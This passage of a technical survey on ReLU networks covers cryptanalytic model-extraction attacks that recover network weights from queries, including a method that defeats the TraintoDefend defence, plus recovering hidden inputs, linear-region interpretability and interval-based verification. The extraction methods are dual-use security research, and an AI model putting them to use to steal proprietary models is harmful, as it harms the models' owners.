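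In *Navigating the Deep*, this vote found only five or six of the eight signs in most deeper layers of a small network. A single wrong sign usually prevents recovery of the next layer. The improved method uses the vote only for neurons with a clear majority, which leaves few enough unknowns to solve the equations for the rest. It found every sign in that network and made no errors in a network with eight layers of 256 neurons, where the vote alone made 15. In both comparisons, the attacker already had all preceding weights.

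Signs are harder to find from labels, because the observer cannot measure how much the output changes. The first polynomial-time method for labels starts at a bend in the decision boundary and walks along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. It treats the side where this happens sooner as the active side, and each comparison counts as one vote on the sign. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Normal Alignment* that only 52% to 57% of this method's votes were correct in a network with eight layers of 64 neurons. If 200 votes were independent and each had a 53% chance of being right, the majority would be wrong about one time in five.

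Two papers from September 2026 use the bend instead of moving away from it. The decision boundary has one direction on each side of the bend, and only the direction on the active side includes the target neuron's contribution. Tang and colleagues prove under statistical assumptions that the vector describing the active side is longer on average, and they use this difference to vote on the sign. About 70% of the votes were correct in deep layers. Combined with equations like those in *Navigating the Deep*, the votes recovered all 512 signs in the eight-layer network and all 320 in a second network. With the older votes, the same combination recovered 469 and 296.

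In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) find each neuron's sign by comparing how closely each side's vector aligns with the neuron's weights. This alignment varies more from bend to bend on the active side. The method needs no queries beyond those used to find the bends. With 50 bends per neuron, it found 506 of 510 signs in a network with five layers of 128 neurons, while the older method found 337 from the same bends.

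These figures measure sign recovery alone. Both groups supplied the correct earlier layers and the target layer's weights without their signs, so errors from previous steps could not accumulate. Tang and colleagues also computed the boundary directions in their eight-layer network from its parameters instead of through queries. They estimated that an attacker would need more than two billion queries.

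### How far complete extraction has come

A complete attack has to work with its own imperfect results from earlier layers. Before 2026, the best attempt on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons recovered three layers, then found only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth within 36 hours. The newer attacks go further, but still on small networks:

| Attack | Answers | Hidden layers | Result |
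|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigating the Deep* | Outputs | 8 layers of 8, with 3,072 inputs | All layers; 99.90% of the weights that matter |
| *Navigating the Deep* | Outputs | 8 layers of 8, with 784 inputs | All layers; 99.68% of the weights that matter |
| *Navigating the Deep* | Outputs | 8 layers of 16, with 784 inputs | Six layers; stopped in the seventh |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 4 or 6 layers of 16 | Same label on over 98% of random inputs |

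The percentages of recovered weights make the attack look more successful than it was. Most weights belong to the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, and a single missing weight in a deep layer can affect many inputs. In the second network, the attack recovered all the relevant weights for only about 75% of inputs. One unreachable weight in the seventh layer was in use for 11% of inputs. Where all the relevant weights were recovered, the copy's output had a relative error of at most 0.00003.

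Extracting deeper networks also takes far more queries. The second network has only 6,793 parameters, but the attack used about 300 million queries, or more than 40,000 per parameter. The largest network that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted in 2020 took about 30 queries per parameter. Most of the additional queries are used to collect thousands of switching points for each layer, so that the attack can reject points from deeper layers and complete partial weight vectors. *Navigating the Deep* identifies rounding errors as the main obstacle to extracting even deeper networks.

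The attack by Ito and colleagues is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks; an earlier demonstration used an artificial network with untrained weights. The copies include all neurons except those that are never or almost never active. When no bend of the target neuron reveals a weight, the attack uses bends caused by neurons in the next layer. The copies agreed with the originals on 98% of 100,000 inputs of normally distributed noise, which does not measure how often they agree on real images.

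### Training neurons to look alike

In 2025, Kurian and Aysu proposed TraintoDefend, a defence that adds a penalty during training to push the weight vectors of chosen neurons towards each other. They expected similar neurons to switch together, so that a gradient jump would mix their weights. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* traces this failure to a different cause. Around the switching points of six protected networks, small test steps of 0.0001 crossed two first-layer boundaries at once in 15 of about 300,000 tests on one network and never on the other five, so the attacker could still measure individual neurons. The attack failed later, when it grouped measurements by neuron, because it accepted two measurements as a match if about ten of 784 weights agreed.

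The reply changes only this matching rule. The new rule finds the single factor that best aligns all the weights two measurements share, then requires both the weights and the biases to agree under that factor. Recovery of the first layer, up to signs, rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with relative errors of at most 0.0000002. The experiments cover only the first layer, the layer the defence protects.

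A stronger penalty might not help much. It acts on weights but not on biases, and two neurons with equal weights and different biases have parallel boundaries that an attacker can still find separately. If the biases also converge, the neurons become close in the sense of Chen and colleagues. The attacker can then no longer tell them apart, but in a network with one hidden layer she can replace the whole group with at most two neurons and lose little accuracy.

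## Recovering one input from the neurons it activates

An observer who knows a network's weights can reverse the search to look for a hidden input. If she can change the thresholds, each test can halve the range of one unknown number. If they are fixed, she sees a single activation pattern, which only narrows the input to one linear region.

### Searching one coordinate at a time

Suppose the hidden input has d entries, each in a known interval of length L. A neuron with weight 1 on one entry and weight 0 on all others has that entry as its projection. By moving the neuron's threshold, the observer can find the entry to a precision of ε in ⌈log₂(L/ε)⌉ tests, as in the search for a single threshold. All d entries together take

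d·⌈log₂(L/ε)⌉

tests. This is nearly optimal. The possible inputs fill (L/ε)ᵈ cells with sides of length ε, so, as with the hyperplane in the last section, every method needs at least d·log₂(L/ε) tests. The two numbers are equal if L/ε is a power of two, and otherwise differ by less than one test per entry. An observer who sees the states of d neurons at once can search all entries in parallel, so the number of rounds does not grow with d.

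If she can change only the biases, she has to find the input's projections onto the existing weight vectors and then solve for the input. For the hidden input (2, 3), two neurons with weights (3, 4) and (4, −3) give projections of 18 and −1, which determine both entries. An error of 0.01 in the second projection moves the solution by 0.002. If the second neuron has weights (3, 4.1) instead, its projection is 18.3, and the same error moves the solution by about 0.17 because the two weight vectors are almost parallel.

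### A puzzle with hidden images

Google set a puzzle of this kind in its 2022 hacking contest. A server held 34 hidden images, each showing one character of a secret text. Each image had 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers in all. The server ran the images through a network with four hidden ReLU neurons and 128 outputs, one per character code. For each image, it printed the character to which the network gave a probability above one half, or a question mark if there was none. Contestants could set every weight and bias.

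4yn (2022) explains in *Google CTF 2022* that training the network to read, as the puzzle suggested, was a bad idea because there were too few training images and four hidden neurons were too few for the task. It was easier to use a neuron to test whether a single colour value exceeds a threshold. The neuron is active only if it does, and the server then prints a chosen character instead of a question mark. A colour value has 256 possible levels, so halving the range with each test finds it in 8 tests, and a complete image of 768 values takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 tests.

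The printed answer shifts the threshold slightly. 4yn set a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 but found that the test effectively compared the pixel with 0.55. The other 127 outputs are zero, so the chosen output must exceed ln 127, or about 4.84, before its probability passes one half. With an outgoing weight of 100, the colour value must exceed the threshold by 0.048, or about 12 levels. A weight of 10,000 would reduce this shift to about an eighth of a level.

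Each query produced an answer for all 34 images, and the best next threshold differs from image to image, so halving is less attractive. Splitting the intervals for all images together, as for many switching points on one line, takes up to 131 tests per colour value, compared with 255 for testing every threshold. But the contestants did not need exact colours. sigflag's *google ctf 2022 ocr* describes a solution with three fixed thresholds per value, which was enough to make the text readable. This takes 2,304 tests for all the images and, according to sigflag, roughly 800 seconds. 4yn reports that the official solution used only two thresholds.

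An answer can also carry more than one bit. 4yn gave the four neurons different thresholds and combined them so that the server printed a different character for each quarter of the brightness scale. A later version distinguished 16 levels, or four bits, per query. Two such queries could in principle find one of 256 levels, because the second could divide the sixteenth of the scale found by the first.

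### The region behind one pattern

With fixed thresholds, the state of each neuron gives one inequality. In the three-neuron network from the first section, neurons 1 and 2 compute x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and neuron 3 adds their outputs and subtracts 1. Suppose the observer sees the pattern 110. Because neurons 1 and 2 are both active, the sum in neuron 3 is 2x₁ − 1. The pattern therefore means that

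- x₁ − x₂ > 0,
- x₁ + x₂ > 0,
- 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 0.

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The hidden input could be any point inside it, and looking at the same pattern again cannot narrow the choice.

Other patterns give different inequalities for neuron 3. For 011, only neuron 2 contributes, so the third condition is x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0. This implies x₁ + x₂ > 0, so the observer can drop the condition from neuron 2.

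*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to deep networks. Once the states in all earlier layers are fixed, each sum in the next layer is an affine function of the input, and its sign adds one inequality. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a region. If the inputs are bounded, this region is a *polytope*, a body with flat faces such as a polygon or a cube. A network with 1,000 neurons adds at most 1,000 inequalities to those that bound the inputs, so a single region is easy to write down.

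Listing every region is much harder. The AffineLens program starts in one region, crosses each of its faces into the neighbouring regions, and continues until it finds no new ones. Wei and colleagues prove that this search finds every region. AffineLens checks which neighbours exist by solving linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. For a layer of m neurons with d inputs, the number of linear programs can grow like m^(d+1). With 100 neurons, that is on the order of a million programs for two inputs and 10²² for ten.

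### How many neurons a given precision needs

The size of the regions depends on how many there are. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) derives the single-layer count quoted in the first section, starting in the plane and adding one line at a time. A new line crosses the m existing lines at m points, which divide it into m + 1 pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. Starting with one region, m lines therefore give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + m) regions. In d dimensions, the new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions divided by the existing ones, so the number of new regions is the count for m hyperplanes in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step gives the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose j" for j from 0 to d. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) notes that an arrangement reaches this maximum only if its hyperplanes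 are in general position. In the plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at one point.

Now suppose one pattern must always determine every entry of the input to a precision of ε. Each region can then fill at most one cell's volume, so there must be at least (L/ε)ᵈ regions. For m ≥ d, the sum of binomial coefficients is at most (e·m/d)ᵈ, where e is about 2.718. A single layer therefore needs at least

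m = d·L/(e·ε)

neurons. A grid with L/ε − 1 thresholds for each entry uses d·(L/ε − 1), so it is optimal up to a factor of about 2.7. Halving ε roughly doubles the number of neurons in a fixed layer but adds only d tests to an adaptive search. For entries with 256 levels:

| Entries | Tests with movable thresholds | Fixed neurons, at least | Fixed neurons in a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 255 | 255 |
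| 2 | 16 | 362 | 510 |
| 768 | 6,144 | about 72,000 | 195,840 |

Additional layers can avoid this cost, because they can make fixed thresholds behave like adaptive ones. Consider the function

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

on the interval from 0 to 1. It rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0, so it folds the interval in half and stretches it to its old length. The second neuron is active in the right half. If a second layer applies the same function to f(x), its second neuron is active for x between 0.25 and 0.75, so it cuts both halves in two. For x = 0.3, the second neurons in the first three layers are inactive, active and active, which places x between 0.25 and 0.375. Eight such layers separate 256 intervals with 16 neurons, while a single layer needs 255.

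This network has carefully chosen weights. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that researchers generally obtain lower bounds on the maximum number of regions by constructing such networks. These constructions show what depth makes possible, but a network trained for another purpose may not divide its inputs as efficiently.

### Fixed and adaptive signs

Recovering a signal from the yes-or-no sensors in the first section is the same problem. In *compressed sensing*, engineers recover a signal with few non-zero entries from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. The one-bit version keeps only the sign of each measurement. If all thresholds are zero, doubling a signal leaves every sign unchanged, so at most the signal's direction can be recovered from the signs.

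Baraniuk and colleagues express the error in terms of the oversampling factor

λ = m/(s·log(n/s)),

where m is the number of measurements, n the number of entries and s the number of non-zero entries. With zero thresholds, the error is at least on the order of 1/λ, up to a logarithmic factor, even if the observer knows which entries are non-zero. With adaptive thresholds, it can fall to e^(−cλ) for some constant c. With twice as many measurements, a bound of 0.1 would thus become 0.05 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The region count leads to the same law for fixed thresholds. It also shows that choosing fixed values other than zero would not restore exponential decay.

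In the adaptive method, the observer uses the signs from the first batch to make a rough estimate of the signal. For the next batch, she shifts the hyperplanes to pass near this estimate and spreads them half as widely. She then uses the new signs to estimate the remaining error and correct for it. Each batch halves the bound on the error, so reducing the bound a thousandfold takes about ten batches.

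If the signal is sparse, the batches can be small, because their size only needs to grow with s·log(n/s). For n = 768 entries, of which s = 10 are non-zero, this is about 43 times an unspecified constant, while a search by coordinates needs 768 tests to check every entry once. *Adaptive Recovery of Dictionary-sparse Signals using Binary Measurements* (2018) extends the approach to signals that combine a few patterns from a known collection. The error of this extended method also halves with each stage.

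Adaptivity alone does not guarantee exponential decay. Baraniuk and colleagues compare their method with Sigma-Delta quantisation, an older technique that also adapts to earlier measurements but whose error bounds fall only as a power of λ. Their own method has to calculate where to place the next hyperplanes, and the paper leaves open whether a scheme with little memory could reach the same rate without this calculation.

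### Seeing the active neurons' values

An observer who also sees the output of an active first-layer neuron learns the input's exact projection onto that neuron's weight vector, because the output equals w·x + b. Each active neuron therefore gives one linear equation in the input x. If the weight vectors of the active neurons span the input space, these equations have only one solution, and the observer recovers the input exactly without moving any threshold.

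In the three-neuron network, the input (2, 0) makes neurons 1 and 2 output 2 each. Solving x₁ − x₂ = 2 and x₁ + x₂ = 2 recovers the input. For (0, 2), only neuron 2 is active in the first layer. Its output gives x₁ + x₂ = 2, and neuron 1 being inactive means x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, so the input can lie anywhere on a half-line starting at (1, 1). The output of neuron 3 does not narrow this down, because it depends only on the first layer's outputs.

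A layer is *injective* if two different inputs never give the same outputs. A layer can fail to be injective even if its weight vectors span the space. For example, three neurons without biases and with weights (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) span the plane, and every input except the origin activates at least one of them. Yet (2, 0) and (2, 0.1) activate only the first neuron, which outputs 2 for both. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) gives a similar counterexample and introduces the *directed spanning set*, which requires the weight vectors on the active side to span the space for every input.

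A layer without biases needs at least 2d neurons to recover every possible input of d entries. Except on the boundaries, an input x and its opposite −x activate sets with no neurons in common, and each set must contain at least d neurons. A layer of 2d neurons is also enough, because two neurons per entry, with weights 1 and −1, output the entry's positive and negative parts. For 768 entries, 1,536 neurons can therefore determine the input exactly, whereas distinguishing 256 levels from the neurons' states alone would take tens of thousands of neurons.

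If inputs are bounded, d neurons can be enough to recover an input, because suitable biases can keep all of them active for every possible input. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) studies this more realistic case and provides methods to check whether a layer with given weights and biases is injective. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) describes an algorithm that reconstructs any input within a ball.

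Hiding the first layer's outputs makes the problem much harder. *MixCon* (2020) notes that inverting one layer takes only polynomial time. For two-layer ReLU networks, it proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover the input of every network, even approximately, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most experts doubt. An observer who sees only the second layer's outputs does not know which first-layer neurons are active, and there may be exponentially many possibilities. If she also sees the complete activation pattern, the input again satisfies a list of linear equations and inequalities, which she can solve efficiently. The proof concerns the worst case, so some two-layer networks may still be easy to invert.

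### Regions as units of explanation

Within a linear region, a network is an affine function, so some researchers hope to explain networks region by region. Black, Sharkey and colleagues call this approach the *polytope lens*. Scaling up a layer's outputs can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so the same direction in the space of those outputs can have a different effect. This complicates the work of the many interpretability researchers who describe concepts as directions. In one example, scaling up a layer's outputs for a picture of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah. Black and colleagues therefore propose groups of neighbouring regions as the basic units of explanation. Two regions that share a border differ in the state of one neuron, so the network usually treats inputs on both sides similarly.

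Their evidence comes from the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2. When they grouped inputs by a layer's outputs or by activation patterns, most groups had a single recognisable theme, such as a type of animal. They also found more region borders per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but significant, and clearer in later layers. A further prediction, that scaling changes the meaning where borders are dense, held only in part, because the predicted class often changed at large scales, where there were few borders.

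These results do not show that regions explain more than directions do. Any fairly smooth function tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so tight groups would share a theme even if the exact borders were irrelevant. Black and colleagues also found directions that mostly kept a single meaning across many regions. They are unsure whether their approach is worth its added complexity, and they have no method for breaking a region into separate features.

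*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) explains individual predictions by calculating how much each input feature contributes within one region. The calculation reproduces the network's predictions exactly, but this follows from the algebra and would also be true of an untrained network. Each explanation applies only within its region. In the three-neuron network, the output is 2x₁ − 1 for the pattern 111, so x₂ contributes nothing. For 011, the output is x₁ + x₂ − 1, so x₁ and x₂ have equal weight. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of the border x₁ = x₂ can therefore receive quite different explanations.

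A region need not correspond to one class either. If a model with this network labels outputs above 1 "high", the line x₁ = 1 divides the region of 111 into high and low inputs. Conversely, one class usually covers many regions. When Craighero and colleagues grouped handwritten digits by activation pattern and label, the average group contained three to five images, although the largest had up to 2,000. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) translates whole networks into lists of regions with their linear functions. Such a list may describe a network completely, but it explains little if it has thousands of entries.

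Single neurons can also look more informative than they are. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) used eight neurons in GPT-2 Small to predict which words or word fragments a layer would process in a strongly non-linear way. The neurons' on/off states gave an accuracy of 79.2%, and their exact values 78.8%, but always answering "no" would score 75% because the task was to identify the top quarter. The exact values were better at predicting the size of the layer's output, explaining 36% of the variance compared with 22% for the states. Balogh also found a neuron that was active mainly when seven others were not, a pattern that indicated how much the layer mattered. However, switching off this neuron had almost no effect on the model's predictions, and the clean pattern did not reappear in two larger versions of GPT-2.

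A more successful method uses a different kind of region. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fits up to 32,000 overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the internal activations of the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and describes each activation by its cluster's centre and its offset from that centre. Weighted by size of contribution, 96% of this description was interpretable, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as sums of a few learned directions. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods were labelled by different procedures. In most tests, moving activations towards a cluster's centre also steered the models better than using the autoencoders' directions, though prompting the models worked better still.

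These clusters follow the density of the data and have no fixed relation to the thresholds of individual neurons. A concept such as emotion can extend over several clusters. Of 670 clusters that Shafran and colleagues examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. The position within a cluster also matters. On a test of how Gemma tracks the answer to a multiple-choice question, using only the cluster centres reduced the score from 80% to 39%.

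A neuron may need to be active well above its threshold before it indicates something specific. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things over their full range, but that their strongest activations can be as specific as the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer using only a few active features at a time. The paper therefore counts only the 50 or so most active neurons as "on" for each input. A neuron can enter or leave this group without crossing its threshold, so the change need not happen at the border of a linear region.

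## Bounding the possible inputs by splitting boxes

An observer who knows a network's weights and has seen one of its outputs can calculate which inputs could have produced it. If she also saw the complete activation pattern, those inputs form the single polytope described in the last section. But an output usually fits many patterns, so she has to search the whole input space. Testing single points would leave gaps, so she tests boxes, each with one interval per input coordinate, and splits those that give no clear result. The tests take computing time but no queries.

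### Interval arithmetic through one layer

*Interval arithmetic* calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. To add two intervals, we add their lower ends and add their upper ends. To multiply an interval by a weight, we multiply both ends, then swap them if the weight is negative. ReLU replaces negative ends with zero.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small network that steers an aircraft away from an intruder. Its inputs are the distance x₁, between 4 and 6, and the angle of approach x₂, between 1 and 5. Two neurons compute 2x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and the output is the first minus the second.

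- Neuron 1: [8, 12] + [3, 15] = [11, 27]
- Neuron 2: [4, 6] + [1, 5] = [5, 11]
- Output: [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22]

The output therefore lies between 0 and 22 for every input in the box. Its actual range is narrower, from 6 to 16. An output of 22 would require neuron 1 to output 27, which happens only at the input (6, 5), and neuron 2 to output 5, which happens only at (4, 1). Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent although they share their inputs. This *dependency problem* can make the bounds too wide but never too narrow, so conclusions drawn from them are valid.

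### Accepting, rejecting and halving

*Set inversion* means finding all inputs that a function maps into a given target set. Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, describe an algorithm for it called SIVIA, short for set inversion via interval analysis. They used it to find all parameter values of a model that agree with measurements of limited accuracy. It works as follows:

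1. Calculate an interval for the output over the current box.
2. If this interval lies wholly inside the target, accept the box. If it lies wholly outside, reject the box.
3. Otherwise, halve the box and return to step 1 with each half, unless the box is already no wider than ε. In that case, leave it undecided.

The accepted boxes form an inner approximation, which contains only inputs that fit. Together with the undecided boxes, they form an outer approximation, which contains every input that fits. Jaulin's *Interval Robotics* illustrates both with a disc of radius 2. The square from −√2 to √2 in both directions fits inside the disc, and the square from −2 to 2 encloses it.

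*Reliable estimation of a neural network's domain of validity through interval analysis* (Adam, Karras and colleagues, 2015) applied SIVIA to trained neural networks to determine the range of inputs for which a network is valid. *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance* (Adam and Likas, 2022) used set inversion to find which input features matter to a classifier's decision.

To see the algorithm at work, take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two neurons:

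f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The output is the distance between x₁ and x₂. Suppose the observer knows it was at most 0.4. We cut each undecided square into quarters by halving both sides, so that all boxes stay square.

| Side of squares | Tested | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| 1/8 | 56 | 34 | 4 | 18 |
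| 1/16 | 72 | 10 | 24 | 38 |
| 1/32 | 152 | 20 | 54 | 78 |

After 301 tests, the accepted squares cover 59.0% of the input space, and the accepted and undecided squares together cover 66.6%. The correct share is 64%.

The dependency problem delays some of these decisions. On the square from 0 to 0.25 in both directions, each neuron's sum lies in [−0.25, 0.25], so each neuron outputs between 0 and 0.25. Adding the two intervals gives an upper bound of 0.5 for the network's output. But only one neuron can be active at a time, so the output never exceeds 0.25. With exact bounds, the algorithm would have accepted this square immediately.

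### Stopping when every neuron is settled

On the square where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5, the sum in neuron 1 is never negative and the sum in neuron 2 is never positive. The output therefore equals x₁ − x₂ throughout the square. The points that fit are exactly those with x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.4, so splitting the square further would not narrow them down.

The same holds for any ReLU network. Once the intervals show that each neuron stays active or stays inactive across the whole box, the network is affine there. If linear inequalities define the target, the inputs in the box that fit it form a polytope that the observer can write down directly.

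In the example, only squares on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ contain inputs that activate different neurons. If the observer stops cutting the other squares, she tests 1, 4, 8 and 16 squares at the first four sizes. The eight diagonal squares of side 1/8 have an output interval of [0, 0.25], so she accepts them. She finishes with an exact answer after 29 tests, whereas the basic algorithm gave only an approximation after 301.

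She could also avoid boxes altogether and work backwards through the layers, as Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, explain. They take a final layer that computes −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2 and ask when its output lies between 2 and 3. This requires −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ to lie between 0 and 1, which describes an infinite band. If x₁ and x₂ are the outputs of two ReLU neurons, each combination of active and inactive neurons gives a separate case:

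- If both are active, their sums must lie in the band.
- If only the second is active, its sum must be at most 3.125.
- If only the first is active, there is no solution.
- If both are inactive, every pair of sums fits.

The result is exact, but each earlier layer can divide every piece again. For k layers of n ReLU neurons, the number of pieces can grow in proportion to 2^(kn), which is about a million for two layers of ten neurons.

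### Why the cost is exponential in the dimension

In the table, the number of undecided squares roughly doubles each time their side length halves. These squares lie along the two lines where the output is exactly 0.4, and a line of fixed length crosses about twice as many squares when they are half as wide.

With d inputs, the boundary of a well-behaved set is a surface of d − 1 dimensions. If the input space has sides of length L, the area of this surface is typically on the order of L^(d−1), and a box of side ε covers about ε^(d−1) of it. About

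(L/ε)^(d−1)

boxes therefore remain undecided. Each further halving multiplies this number by 2^(d−1), so for d ≥ 2, the smallest boxes account for most of the work. For d = 1, the boundary consists of isolated points, each level contributes a constant number of boxes, and the total is proportional to log₂(L/ε), as in the search for a single threshold.

For L/ε = 1,024, the estimate is about a thousand boxes for two inputs, a million for three and 10²⁷ for ten. An observer who can move the thresholds finds a hidden input with ten entries in 100 tests, because her search ends in a single cell, while set inversion has to trace a whole surface.

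Stopping at boxes where the network is affine lowers the exponent by one. A box then stays undecided only if it lies near both the boundary of the solution set and the boundary of some neuron. Two surfaces in general position intersect in a set of d − 2 dimensions, which leaves about (L/ε)^(d−2) boxes for each intersection, a number that still grows exponentially with d.

These estimates omit constants that vary from set to set. *The Complexity of Subdivision for Diameter-Distance Tests* (2018), which analyses a similar method for drawing curves and surfaces, points out that a tight bound must account for the location and size of the easy and difficult features. Jaulin and Walter considered SIVIA practical for fewer than about ten unknowns. They found that the list of boxes waiting to be tested stayed short, so computing time was the main limitation.

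If the observer knows that the output was exactly 0.4, rather than at most 0.4, the fitting inputs form two line segments with no interior. The algorithm then accepts no boxes and gives only an outer approximation, so knowing the output exactly does not make the search easier.

### How splitting reduces the excess

The dependency problem appears even in the expression 2x − x. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the correct range, [0, 1]. If we cut the interval into N equal pieces, evaluate the expression on each and combine the results, we get [−1/N, 1 + 1/N], which is only 2/N wider than the correct range. Ten pieces give [−0.1, 1.1].

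Wang and colleagues prove that if the calculated output interval is never more than K times as wide as its input box, cutting every side of a box of width w into N parts leaves an excess of at most 2Kw/N. Each small box's calculated interval is at most Kw/N wide and contains at least one output that really occurs, so it can extend beyond the correct range by at most Kw/N at either end.

Tightening the bound can take many boxes, because cutting every side of a d-dimensional box into N parts produces Nᵈ boxes. For five inputs, reducing the bound tenfold can take 100,000 boxes. The factor K can also be very large, because each layer can multiply the width of an interval by the sum of the absolute weights entering a neuron. With 100 weights of 0.1 or −0.1 per neuron, this sum is 10, so six layers can widen an interval a millionfold.

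A better remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the steering example, both neurons are always active, so the output is (2x₁ + 3x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂. Inserting the input ranges only at the end gives the correct interval, [6, 16]. With plain intervals, splitting the range of x₂ in half only narrows the bounds from [0, 22] to [2, 20]. In tests by Wang and colleagues, these *symbolic intervals* reduced the error of the output bounds by 86% on average.

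A formula cannot pass unchanged through a neuron that may be either active or inactive. If the neuron's sum h can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies below the straight line

u(h − l)/(u − l)

and above the line αh, for any α from 0 to 1. Later programs use such lines to keep an approximate formula. The gap between the lines introduces a new error, which disappears once the neuron is settled.

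Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that, for any ReLU network that classifies three particular points on a line, plain interval arithmetic cannot prove some true statement about how far the inputs can move without changing their labels. For networks with one hidden layer, they place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and require each label to hold up to a distance α from its point. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, interval arithmetic cannot prove this property for any such network, even though networks with the property exist. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough.

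These theorems concern a single calculation without splitting. Splitting helps if there is a gap between the actual outputs and the limit the observer wants to prove, because repeated splitting eventually makes the excess smaller than that gap. If an output reaches the limit exactly, the excess may have to disappear, and the success of the proof then depends on where the boxes are cut.

### Slanted cuts

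*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives an example in which halving input ranges never proves the exact bound. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) outputs the larger of the two inputs, so its output is at most 1. Plain intervals give an upper bound of 2. Replacing the second neuron with its linear upper bound gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. After halving the range of x₁ ten times, keeping the half nearest 1 each time, this method still gives a bound of 1026/1025 on the last piece. Pieces at the corner (1, 1) always contain points on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, so the second neuron can be either active or inactive there.

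A single cut along x₁ = x₂ solves the problem. Where x₂ ≤ x₁, the second neuron is inactive and the output is x₁. Where x₂ > x₁, it is active and the output is x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) = x₂. The output therefore cannot exceed 1 on either side. In the example with the target of 0.4, the same cut would have settled both neurons and replaced all 29 tests.

Hjort and Rezine's program, DCut, chooses an unsettled neuron and cuts along the hyperplane where its sum is zero. For a neuron in a deeper layer, DCut has only a lower and an upper formula for the sum, so it can create three parts: one where the neuron is certainly active, one where it is certainly inactive, and one where it is still unsettled. Each cut requires solving linear programs to find the extent of the new parts.

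Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with Wang and colleagues' program, which halves input ranges, on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons. Both programs had to prove safety properties rather than list all fitting inputs. DCut needed fewer parts in 93.5% of cases. In one case it used 17,532 instead of 621,592, and in another 64 instead of 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because solving its linear programs took more time than it saved by using fewer parts. DCut's slanted cuts are useful mainly where halving produces very many boxes, and Hjort and Rezine suggest first trying methods that need less computation.

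### Input cuts and neuron cuts

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that can split either the range of an input or the state of a neuron. In each part, it uses linear formulas to bound the network's output from below and above. The inputs where the lower formula meets the target condition form a polytope inside the true solution set for that part, because the network must meet the condition there too. The upper formula gives a polytope that contains the true solution set. The program then splits the part where the polytope's volume differs most from that of the true solution set. It estimates these volumes from random samples. An inaccurate estimate can lead to a poor choice of split, but not to a wrong polytope.

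An input cut narrows the sums of all neurons that depend on the input and may settle several at once. A neuron cut is certain to settle only one neuron, but it does so no matter how many inputs there are. With 784 inputs, halving every range just once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Zhang and colleagues compared the two strategies on three control tasks with few inputs, aiming for an inner approximation that covered at least 75% of the solution set:

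| Task | Polytopes, input cuts | Polytopes, neuron cuts | Seconds, input cuts | Seconds, neuron cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 3 | 106 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 36 | 134 | 35.1 | 14.2 |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | 2 | 226 | 3.6 | 34.9 |

Input cuts gave far fewer polytopes in all three tasks, but they took longer on the spacecraft task because the program tries a cut in every input before choosing one.

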